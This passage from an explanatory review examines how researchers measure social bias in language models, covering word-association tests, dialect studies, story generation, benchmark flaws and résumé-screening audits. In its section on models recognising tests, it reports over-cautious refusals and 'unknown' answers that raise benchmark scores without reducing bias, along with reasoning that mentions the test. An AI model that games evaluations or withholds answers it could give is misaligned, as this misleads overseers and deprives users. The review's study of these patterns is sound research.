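score = (stereotyped share of group A's words) + (stereotyped share of group B's words) − 1

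A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means every choice went against it. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and "boy" after physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the seven subjects in each group follow the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The paper describes GPT-4 as "250% more likely" to associate science with boys, but five is 150% more than two.

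A program that dealt seven words to each child at random would score at least 0.43 about one time in seven, so this response alone is no evidence of bias. The evidence comes from repeating the test many times. Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found consistent biases on 19. In a companion test, the models made small decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. These decisions also leaned towards the stereotypes, though less strongly, and the models refused to answer in about a fifth of cases.

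GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This is the most dramatic result and the hardest to interpret, because the basic prompt does not mention people and English speakers also use "black" for moods and bad days. The models' bias was smaller when the prompts used African names instead of the word "black", which suggests that the colour accounts for part of the effect. The names still produced some bias, so the colour does not account for all of it.

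Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause inside models and found that post-training strengthened these associations. When the context was ambiguous, post-trained models did not represent race in their early internal states, while models without that training did. The researchers think this keeps the models' safeguards from activating. The finding also supports a more innocent explanation, because a model that does not treat "black" as a race in such a prompt may be answering about the colour.

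Newer models do not all behave like GPT-4. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They compared models that answered at once with models that first wrote out their reasoning. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
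|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. For Claude, the researchers changed only the reasoning setting. Anyone who reports "the bias of Claude Opus 4.1" therefore has to say whether reasoning was on.

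Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but which tend to appear near words for bad things. They found that reasoning did not weaken these associations to a similar degree, which makes it more likely that the reasoning models had learned to avoid social stereotypes in particular.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapts the word test to medicine. The average score over 12,000 runs was 0.38. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and a very small Qwen model scored 0.22, which is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to show stronger associations.

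### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models for racism without mentioning race. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. They asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might have, and how a court should treat them. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old.

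The models matched African American English with worse traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Yet when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions.

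No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't measure outcomes for real defendants. But the design avoids the trouble with the word "black", and it resembles ordinary use in that people write to chatbots in their own dialect every day without mentioning race.

### How long a model reasons

All these tests judge a model by its answers. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) instead measures how much reasoning comes before the answer. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) likens this measure to people's reaction times in the Implicit Association Test. Lee and Lai's study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026, and the preprint describes the method in detail.

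The prompt lists men's names, women's names, career words and family words, followed by a rule to group men with career and women with family, or the reverse. It ends with the question of which category "Steve" belongs to. Because the rule determines the answer, the researchers compared only the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text the model writes before it answers. They ran ten such tests on five models, using the word lists Caliskan and colleagues had collected for embeddings, and sent 12,920 requests to each of the three commercial models.

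Four of the models usually reasoned longer when the rule went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, used 53% more tokens on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender.

All five models also reasoned longer when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. *The First Impression Problem* reports that reasoning models produce more text on many kinds of task when their reasoning conflicts with their initial guess. Extra tokens therefore indicate that a rule conflicted with the model's expectations, which may be prejudiced, accurate or unrelated to social groups.

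A user who gave these instructions would also get the same answer about Steve in either case, perhaps after a slightly longer wait. Lee and Lai suggest that reasoning could be worse on tasks that contradict a stereotype. That would matter to users, but testing it requires questions that a model can get right for one group and wrong for another.

### Stories in ten languages

Most of these tests are in English and ask for single words or short decisions. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other language models then extracted the character's gender, religion, education and other attributes from the stories.

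Most of the researchers work for Giskard, an AI security specialist according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). Such a company has an interest in customers worrying about their chatbots, but Giskard has released the stories and the code, so others can check the results.

The study counts a link between two attributes if it is statistically significant and has a "lift" of at least 2:

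lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here P(b) is the share of characters who have attribute b, and P(b | a) is the share among characters to whom the prompt gave attribute a. The researchers found 1,580 such links and asked 247 people in Britain whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) links that the raters considered harmful, along with about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 tended to put Jewish characters in finance.

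Lift measures how unusual a link is, not how common it is. If 1% of all characters and 3% of rich characters were Jewish, the lift would be 3, even though 97% of rich characters would not be Jewish. If half of all characters were women, an occupation with 90% women would have a lift of only 1.8, which is below the threshold. The threshold therefore picks up small shifts towards rare groups and can miss large shifts towards women or men. The tallies of harmful links show that no model was free of them, but they are a poor measure of how biased each model is.

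The results also depended on which attribute the prompt specified. When the prompt specified a woman, only three models gave her an administrative job often enough to count when the stories from all languages were pooled. When the prompt specified an administrative job instead, models made the character a woman often enough to count in all ten languages.

About half of the harmful links appeared in no more than two languages. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A chatbot that passes a test in English may therefore still produce stereotypes in Hindi. The pattern was similar across models, which chance would not explain. Some of the variation could still be chance, since each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute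 in each language, and a link just below the threshold counts as absent.

The raters are a weaker point. About eight British people judged each link, and they may not recognise what is insulting in Ukrainian or Hindi.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models share many stereotypes because they share training data and post-training methods. This could explain the overlap, but the stories don't show how much each cause contributes, because every model in the study had been through both pretraining and post-training.

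### Forced choices and leading prompts

Many prompt tests make the model choose between groups. If the model always writes the more probable name, even a very slight preference can produce the highest possible bias score, as it can with the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs.

To test how much the comparison matters, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, and the bias shrank. GPT-4 mostly answered yes when asked whether female students should study science, although it had tended to give science to the man when dividing subjects between a man and a woman. A gap remained for unfavourable assignments, where the ratio of yes to no answers was 0.85 for members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for other people.

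They consider comparisons the better test because psychologists have found that people's biases show up more when they compare candidates than when they judge one alone. Some real requests also force a choice, as when a recruiter with one vacancy asks which of two applicants to interview. But a question about one person is closer to real use when someone asks a chatbot what to study.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked three models why a person had succeeded or failed, and offered effort, ability, task difficulty and luck as explanations. Even with four options, a sensible person who knew only the name and the outcome might decline to pick any. The researchers conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their findings do not fit this well. When the models assessed people one at a time, they attributed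 outcomes to effort and ability more for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and mostly attributed white men's outcomes to circumstances.

A prompt can also encourage a model to use stereotypes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman had GPT-4 Turbo write short biographies for 252 Jewish and non-Jewish names. They told it to imagine being a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit characters' traits. AI systems then rated the characters with Jewish names as more competent and dominant but less warm and likable, even though the researchers had removed signs of religion from the texts.

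The instruction presents a name as a clue to character, so a model that follows it has to use whatever associations it has. The result is good evidence that the model can connect Jewish names with these traits. A request for a staff profile contains no such instruction, and the model might write about Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson in the same way.

Wording can also reduce bias. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypical depictions, the stories contained fewer harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. Careful researchers therefore try several wordings and report how much the results vary. Bai and colleagues did this for both of their tests, so one odd phrasing is unlikely to have produced their results.

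### Faulty test items

Even a consistent result can mislead if the test's questions are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four collections of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. They found that the collections often don't make clear what they measure, and that many pairs rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

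Some of the examples that *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) uses to illustrate its own test have such faults. One has the model complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft" or "determined". These words are not opposites, and both completions generalise about girls. Another introduces an Arab man and then calls him either a terrorist or a pacifist. Choosing "pacifist" counts as avoiding the stereotype, although an ordinary text about an Arab man would probably mention neither.

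A third treats "Our housekeeper is a Mexican" and "Our housekeeper is an American" as equally likely for an unbiased model. But a model that had learned the real proportions from accurate text would almost certainly give one a higher probability than the other.

People in the United States wrote the items, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on which option was the stereotype. That check shows that people recognise the stereotype, but not that the alternative is a fair comparison. An automatic classifier rated 41% of the stereotyped options as negative, compared with 33% of the alternatives, so a model that simply favoured negative language would look somewhat prejudiced.

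These faults can hide a bias as easily as create one. They matter less when researchers change only a name in an otherwise identical text, because any oddity in the text then affects both groups.

### Models that recognise a test

People who know they are taking a bias test may answer more carefully, and chatbots sometimes show signs of noticing too. In Lee and Lai's experiment, "IAT" appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning for 16% of the requests it did not refuse. Claude's reasoning also discussed bias far more often than that of the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Claude refused about a fifth of all requests. Nearly all of these refusals came in the tests on race, and most came when the rule followed the stereotype, whereas o3-mini refused mostly when the rule went against the stereotype.

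Lee and Lai plausibly attribute Claude's unusual results to its safety training. Recognizing the test does not by itself explain these results, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often when the rule went against the stereotype but reasoned longer when the rule followed it.

Reading a model's written reasoning is an imperfect way to find out whether it is responding to the form of a test. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says there is "no guarantee" that such text is meaningful, so a model might respond to the test's form without mentioning it.

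The problem affects tests that models pass as well as those they fail. A BBQ question looks like an exam question, and a model can learn that "unknown" is usually a safe answer to such questions. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this habit by testing two versions of a prompt on three open models. One version told the model to rely only on the text and to watch for bias. For Qwen3-14B, this cut wrong answers from 1.30% to 0.16% on questions that the text left open. But on questions that the text did answer, wrong answers rose from 11% to 29%, and most of these errors were answers of "unknown".

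A user who needed an answer from the text would find the model much less useful after the warning, but someone who tested it with only the open questions would conclude that the warning had made it fairer. This kind of caution can produce a high score on BBQ without changing what the model associates with each group.

### Striking outputs and missing denominators

The outputs that people share are rarely typical. Suppose a chatbot gives a sexist answer to 1% of prompts about work. Someone who tries 200 prompts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and a screenshot of it will look the same as one from a chatbot that gives sexist answers every time. The screenshot can prove that the model produced those words, but readers need to know how many prompts were tried to judge anything more.

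McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They report that the stories associated men with plans and ambitions, and women with emotions and relationships. A pattern across many stories is better evidence than one screenshot, but the title describes a particularly vivid contrast, and readers who remember only the title may think most of the stories were like that. The article also attributes the pattern to the chatbots' training text, but the stories alone cannot establish that cause.

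Researchers can mislead in the same way by choosing among accurate figures. On the open BBQ questions, Ramineni and colleagues found error rates between 0.16% and 2.28%, depending on the model and prompt. Generally, between 48% and 83% of those errors matched the stereotype. A researcher could report that up to 83% of a model's mistakes were prejudiced, or that it gave a stereotyped answer to fewer than one question in forty. Only one of the two wrong answers to each question fits the stereotype, so random mistakes would match it half the time, which makes 83% a sign of bias but not 48%.

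Both figures are worth reporting because the share of errors shows which way a model leans when it is wrong, and the error rate shows how often it is wrong on the test. Neither measures how often this happens with real users, because they do not ask BBQ questions.

### Unforeseen uses

Bai and colleagues propose using word associations as a "first indicator" of where to look for bias, because nobody can list in advance every decision that a model may influence. This is their reply to the objection that nobody asks a chatbot to sort words into "black" and "white". An association that seems harmless in a sorting test could affect a letter of recommendation or a summary of a complaint.

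The dialect study makes this reply more convincing. Someone who tested those models only with open questions about African Americans would have found little wrong, and few developers would have thought to check how the models judged a writer's grammar. An association that affects one in 100,000 requests is also too rare for most tests to detect, but it would affect 1,000 requests a day in a chatbot that answers 100 million.

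The reply is weaker when a test result disappears under the conditions in which people use the model. The low scores of o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning are somewhat reassuring about services that leave reasoning on, but not about a company that turns it off to save money.

Developers also should not pursue a word-association score of zero above all else. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. A model that assists moderators, for example, needs information about what people say about Jews and money in order to flag an antisemitic joke. The same information becomes harmful if the model uses it to guess an applicant's character from a surname, and developers cannot tell from a word-association score which way the model will use it.

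## Whether test scores predict bias in tasks

A word-association score would be more useful to developers if it predicted how a model treats people in a task. To check this, researchers test many models with different scores on the same task. If the score is a good predictor, the models with the most biased scores should also treat groups most unequally in the task. Researchers call a measure taken from the model itself "intrinsic" and a measure of errors or decisions in a task "extrinsic".

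For years, people who tried to remove bias from embeddings assumed that scores on bias tests predicted bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 recent conference papers that used the WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no study that had checked whether a lower score leads to less bias in an application.

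### Embeddings with more or less bias

The researchers needed embeddings with a wide range of bias scores, so they used two methods to make some more biased and others less. The first was to remove sentences from the training text, never more than 5% of it. To lower the bias, they removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one calling a woman a talented housekeeper. To raise it, they removed sentences that went against the stereotype. The second method was to change the finished embedding, moving some pairs of words closer together and others further apart.

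They then built two kinds of program on these embeddings. One identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and it still does if "he" becomes "she". A biased program makes more mistakes with "she". The other kind detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and is biased if it works better for tweets aimed at one group than at another. For both, the researchers compared precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

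Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the tasks held in all conditions. The pronoun task came closest, with higher WEAT scores correlating with larger gaps between stereotyped and other sentences for word2vec embeddings, but not for fastText embeddings. In the English hate speech task, higher scores correlated with larger gaps in recall when the researchers had changed the bias by altering the finished embedding, but with smaller gaps when they had altered the text used to train it. For gender bias in Spanish, they found no positive correlation under any condition.

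Even without any changes, the choice of embedding method could reverse the bias in the task. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trace the mistaken assumption to a change in how people used the WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues designed it to show that embeddings contain the associations that psychologists find in people. Later researchers used it to predict how biased a system would be, through what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They still recommend the WEAT for studying bias in human texts, but not for measuring progress in removing bias from systems.

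A bias score can also fall while most of the information behind it remains. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from Britain's financial regulator, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tested six widely used embeddings before and after a standard debiasing procedure. The procedure generally removed the stereotypes that the WEAT had found. But the researchers could still train a program to predict from a word's debiased embedding which group the word had leaned towards. A program that recommends financial products could pick up the same pattern. They conclude that developers have to evaluate bias separately for each use, and they leave the effects on consumers to future research.

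### Matching the words to the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues may have obtained their result because the score and the task measured different biases. One of their WEAT scores compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task concerned physicians and secretaries. An embedding could link mathematics with men without linking physicians with them.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with words taken from the task's own data. For the pronoun task, they used its occupations and pronouns. For hate speech, they looked for words that were typical of hateful tweets or of tweets about each group. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias, and compared the rankings by WEAT score with the rankings by bias in the task. These are the ranges of the rank correlations,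 across two embedding methods and several measures of error:

| Bias in the task | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with the usual word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white and African American English | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, the score predicted bias in the pronoun task very well, but it still barely predicted bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to use more than the associations of single words. The pronoun task is much closer to what the WEAT measures, since the program has to connect "he" or "she" with one of two occupations.

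The high correlations should be interpreted cautiously because Katô and Miyao also used the matching words to change the embeddings. For example, they moved "secretary" away from "she", measured the distance between such words, and then gave the program sentences about secretaries. This is good evidence that these associations affect the program's answers, but weaker evidence that the score would predict differences between embeddings that nobody had altered this way. The program was also still biased at a WEAT score of zero, doing better on stereotyped sentences by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

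A developer also needs labelled examples from the task to choose matching words, and can usually test the program directly on those examples instead.

### Bias from pretraining and from the task's data

Embeddings supply only part of the information a program uses. Many companies instead fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of their own task. If a stereotype from pretraining survives fine-tuning, removing it once from the pretrained model would improve every program built on that model.

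In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations, they compared how often the model correctly classified people whose biographies had used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he". It correctly classified male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

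The researchers then applied a debiasing method to RoBERTa before fine-tuning. It reduced the model's tendency to link pronouns with occupations, but the fine-tuned model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. They also replaced RoBERTa with a version without pretraining. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the bias for each occupation was almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.93.

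In the ordinary model, the link between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.43 with bias after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to a common cause. The pretraining text and the biographies used in fine-tuning both reflect which jobs men and women do, so a model can learn the same pattern from either. In their statistical analysis, the share of women among an occupation's biographies predicted bias after fine-tuning much better than the pretrained model's associations did.

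Cleaning the fine-tuning data did not work either. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the results, and it left the differences in how the biographies were worded.

A second task showed that pretraining can matter too. Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and checked how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people. Removing every comment that mentioned such a group from the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. The model even classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because it had seen the word used as an insult during pretraining. Without pretraining, removing all these comments eliminated the original pattern of bias, but if even a few remained, the model still learned the same biases.

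Either source can therefore produce bias when the other is removed. A developer who cleans only one may see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the source they cleaned played no part. This also qualifies Yahia and colleagues' view that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, because changing the pretrained model alone was not enough for these classifiers.

Other ways of reducing bias before fine-tuning may work better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a whole model on one task with an added objective of reducing bias, then fine-tuning it on another task without that objective. The reduction in bias could carry over to the new task. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their results, since fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned earlier. Their debiasing method only subtracted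 certain directions from the model's embeddings.

Model size can also affect test scores and bias in tasks differently. In Ali and colleagues' experiments with BERT, larger models trained on Common Crawl were generally more biased before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on toxic comments, larger models were generally less biased, whichever corpus they had been trained on. One likely reason is that larger models make fewer mistakes overall, which leaves less room for a gap between groups. Someone who chose the smallest model for its low bias score could therefore end up with the most biased moderation tool. But all four sizes still associated "gay" and "homosexual" with toxicity. The largest model also had only 110 million parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's models.

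### Short tests and bedtime stories

Companies often use chatbots without fine-tuning them for a task, so researchers have to compare different kinds of prompt instead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short bias tests, which they call "trick tests", with longer pieces of writing that people might request. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

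In one short test, the model had to say whom a pronoun referred to, as in the sentence about the physician. In another, it continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. For the longer texts, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, a description of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They generated 30 or 64 texts for each request and each of 40 occupations, and used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

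They summarised the results with three measures:

neutrality = average of | share male − share female |

skew = average of ( share male − share female )

stereotype = average of ( share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it )

Which of two models is more biased can depend on the measure, even within a single task. Suppose one model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of plumbers men. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew is 0 because the two occupations cancel out. A second model that makes everyone a man has a neutrality score of 1, a skew of 1 and a stereotype score of 0.

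Among the three Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have chosen it. In the longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and request. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The pattern was similar for Flan-PaLM.

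Nine comparisons of three related models are enough to rule out that the short tests predict bias in longer texts very well, but the tests could still be modest predictors. Bias in one kind of longer text also did not reliably predict bias in another. A model that wrote relatively unbiased bedtime stories did not necessarily write unbiased paragraphs for language learners, so replacing a short test with one realistic task would not have solved the company's problem unless it was the task the company had in mind.

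The study also compares models with each other, which is different from checking whether a bias found in a test appears in a task at all. Even if every model linked nurses with women in every test, the rankings could disagree because of small differences between the models. Bai and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging about whether biases found in tests appear in tasks, since the models' small decisions were biased in the same direction as their word associations.

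Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the requests themselves, without reviewing how people phrase such requests. Llama 2 is also several generations old. Newer models can reason before they answer, and Apsel and Jones's results for Claude Opus 4.1 suggest that a score measured without reasoning may not predict bias in a task that uses it.

### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers studying bias in hiring can simulate the hiring decision instead of using a general bias score. Most do this with paired résumés, the design Bertrand and Mullainathan used to test real employers. The copies of a résumé differ only in the name, so any consistent preference must come from the names.

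Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this on a large scale, using 554 real résumés and 571 real job advertisements in nine occupations, from chief executives to schoolteachers. The first names were typical of black men, black women, white men or white women, with 20 for each group. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among black and white Americans.

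The models were three text embedding models built on Mistral 7B, an open language model. Such a model does not write an opinion about a candidate. It turns the job advertisement and each résumé into lists of numbers, and the cosine between the two lists measures how well they match. The researchers selected the 10% of résumés that best matched each advertisement, and tested whether each group had an equal share. Nine occupations and three models made 27 tests for each comparison. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each side had a significant advantage:

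| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White and black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Black men and black women | 14.8% | 66.7% |
| White and black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |
| White and black names, résumés cut to name and job title | 62.9% | 33.3% |

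The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which white names had any significant advantage. It does not mean that a white applicant has an 85% chance of beating an equally qualified black one.

The results for gender are also puzzling. Men did better than women overall, but women won slightly more tests than men among white candidates and far more among black candidates. These results can all be true because the counts don't reflect how large each advantage was, and the selected candidates differ between the comparisons. But the mixed results are a good reason not to summarise the study as showing that the models prefer men.

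The results fit poorly with the stereotypes that association tests find. One of the models favored women's names for engineering jobs, although women make up only 15.4% of engineers in the US figures that Wilson and Caliskan cite. Someone who knew only that embeddings link engineering with men would have predicted the opposite. The researchers conclude that the models have a general preference for white and male names, regardless of occupation.

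The row for equally common names makes that conclusion doubtful for race. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in text as the names of black men, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan chose white names as common as the black ones, the result reversed, and black names had the advantage in more than half of the tests. Word frequency had distorted the older embedding tests in a similar way.

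A test of whether a model responds to race itself should compare equally common names. If the aim is to measure what happens to applicants, the names should be as common as theirs, because a rejection has the same effect on an applicant whether the model responded to the name being black or to it being rare. Although the white population is larger, each white name should not necessarily be more common, because white applicants may also have a larger number of different names.

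Matching names by frequency is difficult. Wilson and Caliskan counted the names in Dolma because Mistral's training data are secret. Their lists include "May", "Hope", "Virginia" and "Kenya", and the counts for these must be mostly mentions of the month, the feeling, the state and the country. A more common name may also suggest a different age or social class than a rarer one.

Other audits have tested chatbots, which read résumés and give a score or a ranking. Wilson and Caliskan describe a Bloomberg investigation in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked Hispanic women first for human resources jobs twice as often as men. This ranking follows an occupational stereotype, unlike most results from the embedding models.

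*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports an audit of assistants including Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, each in a "fast" and a "slow" version. The results varied with the assistant, the version and the job. The fast version of Copilot scored men and women differently for a finance job, while the slow version's scores differed by race instead for a human resources job. The slow version of Gemini lowered the scores of black men by 6.4 points for the human resources job and those of Hispanic men by 11.6 points for a fraud prevention job, while its scores for most other groups did not change significantly.

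Some of this variety is probably chance. The statistics imply about 108 scores for each assistant and job, or 18 for each combination of race and gender. If the researchers tested race, gender and their combination for each of the six versions and three jobs, they ran 54 tests. Two or three of those would be significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the assistants were biased. The audit lists at least 11 significant results. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them but could easily explain any single one, so they are not a good basis for a company to choose between Copilot and Gemini.

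Audits of hiring bias can disagree without any of them being wrong. One may test an embedding model that matches texts and another a chatbot that judges candidates. Even for a single system, changing the names, the length of the résumé or the job can reverse the result. A headline that AI prefers white candidates, or black ones, leaves out the conditions that produced the preference.

### How large a difference is

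The number of significant tests does not show how much worse the disadvantaged group does. In Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson and Caliskan returned to their data with two other researchers to estimate this. They compared white men with black men in one of the three models, selected the 50 best matches for each job, and divided the lower selection rate by the higher one:

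ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

If the model selects equal shares of both groups, the ratio is 1. A common rule of thumb in American employment cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The average ratio was 0.763, and 55% of cases fell below 0.8. With a threshold of two thirds, only 21% of cases counted as discrimination. Wilson and colleagues point out that there is no empirical evidence that 0.8 is the right threshold, so the estimated risk depends heavily on a convention.

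The figure of 55% also needs a comparison with chance. If an employer picked 50 people by fair lottery from a large pool with equal numbers of black and white men, the split would rarely be exactly 25 and 25. Even 22 and 28 gives a ratio of 0.79, which fails the rule. The lottery would fail about 48% of the time. The ratio would average about 0.81 and would fall below two thirds about 12% of the time.

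By this measure, the model was only moderately worse than a fair lottery. But a lottery favours white men half the time and black men the other half, whereas white men had the advantage in all 27 original tests. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one doesn't show this difference, because it is the same whichever group has the advantage. An audit should report the average advantage and which group it favours, as well as the ratio.

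Many studies leave out even a basic estimate of how much their results might vary. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 reported evaluations of hiring tools, and 21 gave none. Wilson and colleagues also describe the knowledge behind their own risk estimate as weak, because it rests on strong assumptions about how employers use such models.

### The recruiter's part

One of those assumptions is that nobody reviews the model's choices, whereas many employers would say that a person makes the final decision. The hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues suggests that this review is a weak safeguard, because people chose the group that biased advice favoured up to 90% of the time.

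The researchers set the bias of the advice themselves, so their result shows how people respond to a biased tool. An audit is still needed to find out whether a particular tool gives such advice. Suppose an audit finds that a tool gives 60% of its recommendations to white candidates from an evenly divided pool, and an experiment finds that recruiters accept four recommendations in five and otherwise choose evenly. White candidates would then get 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% of the interviews, so their review would remove only a fifth of the imbalance.

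In the experiment, people could still pick a candidate whom the AI had not recommended. But if a tool rejects 90% of applicants before anyone reads their résumés, as in Wilson and Caliskan's simulation, the recruiter cannot correct those rejections.

### From a simulated job to a real one

A simulated decision is better evidence about hiring than a word-association score. The model does a task that employers want done, using the kind of text they receive, and the result is a difference in who gets selected. The paired design also rules out the possibility that one group was better qualified, which is hard to do with real applicants.

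The same design can exaggerate the importance of a name. Suppose a résumé scores 0.700 with a white name and 0.698 with a black one. If those two copies are compared, the one with the white name always ranks higher. But if real candidates' scores typically differ by 0.02 because of their experience, a difference of 0.002 will rarely change who is selected. Wilson and Caliskan found that résumés from the right occupation scored 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations, so qualifications did affect the scores. To estimate the effect of names on a real pool of applicants, one would also need to know how close the scores are near the cut-off.

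Simulations can also miss bias, because real résumés differ in more than names. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found words such as "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's résumés, and "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's. A model that scored the language of men's résumés higher would treat the copies in a paired test identically, because only the names differ. It could still reject more women when screening real résumés, even if the employer removed the names first.

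Wilson and Caliskan also shortened long résumés to 1,300 tokens and gave every group the same number of candidates, so they call the study a simulation in their summary for a general audience, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). Its results would apply most directly to an employer who used one of the same three models to rank résumés by similarity alone. Applying them to any other employer would require knowing which model the screening tool uses, what instructions it receives, how many applicants it rejects, and whether anyone reads the applications it ranks low.

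## Records from systems in use

Records of use are the natural place to look for bias in a deployed system. Employers' records can contain the facts that a simulation has to assume, and a chatbot company's logs show what people asked and what answers they got.

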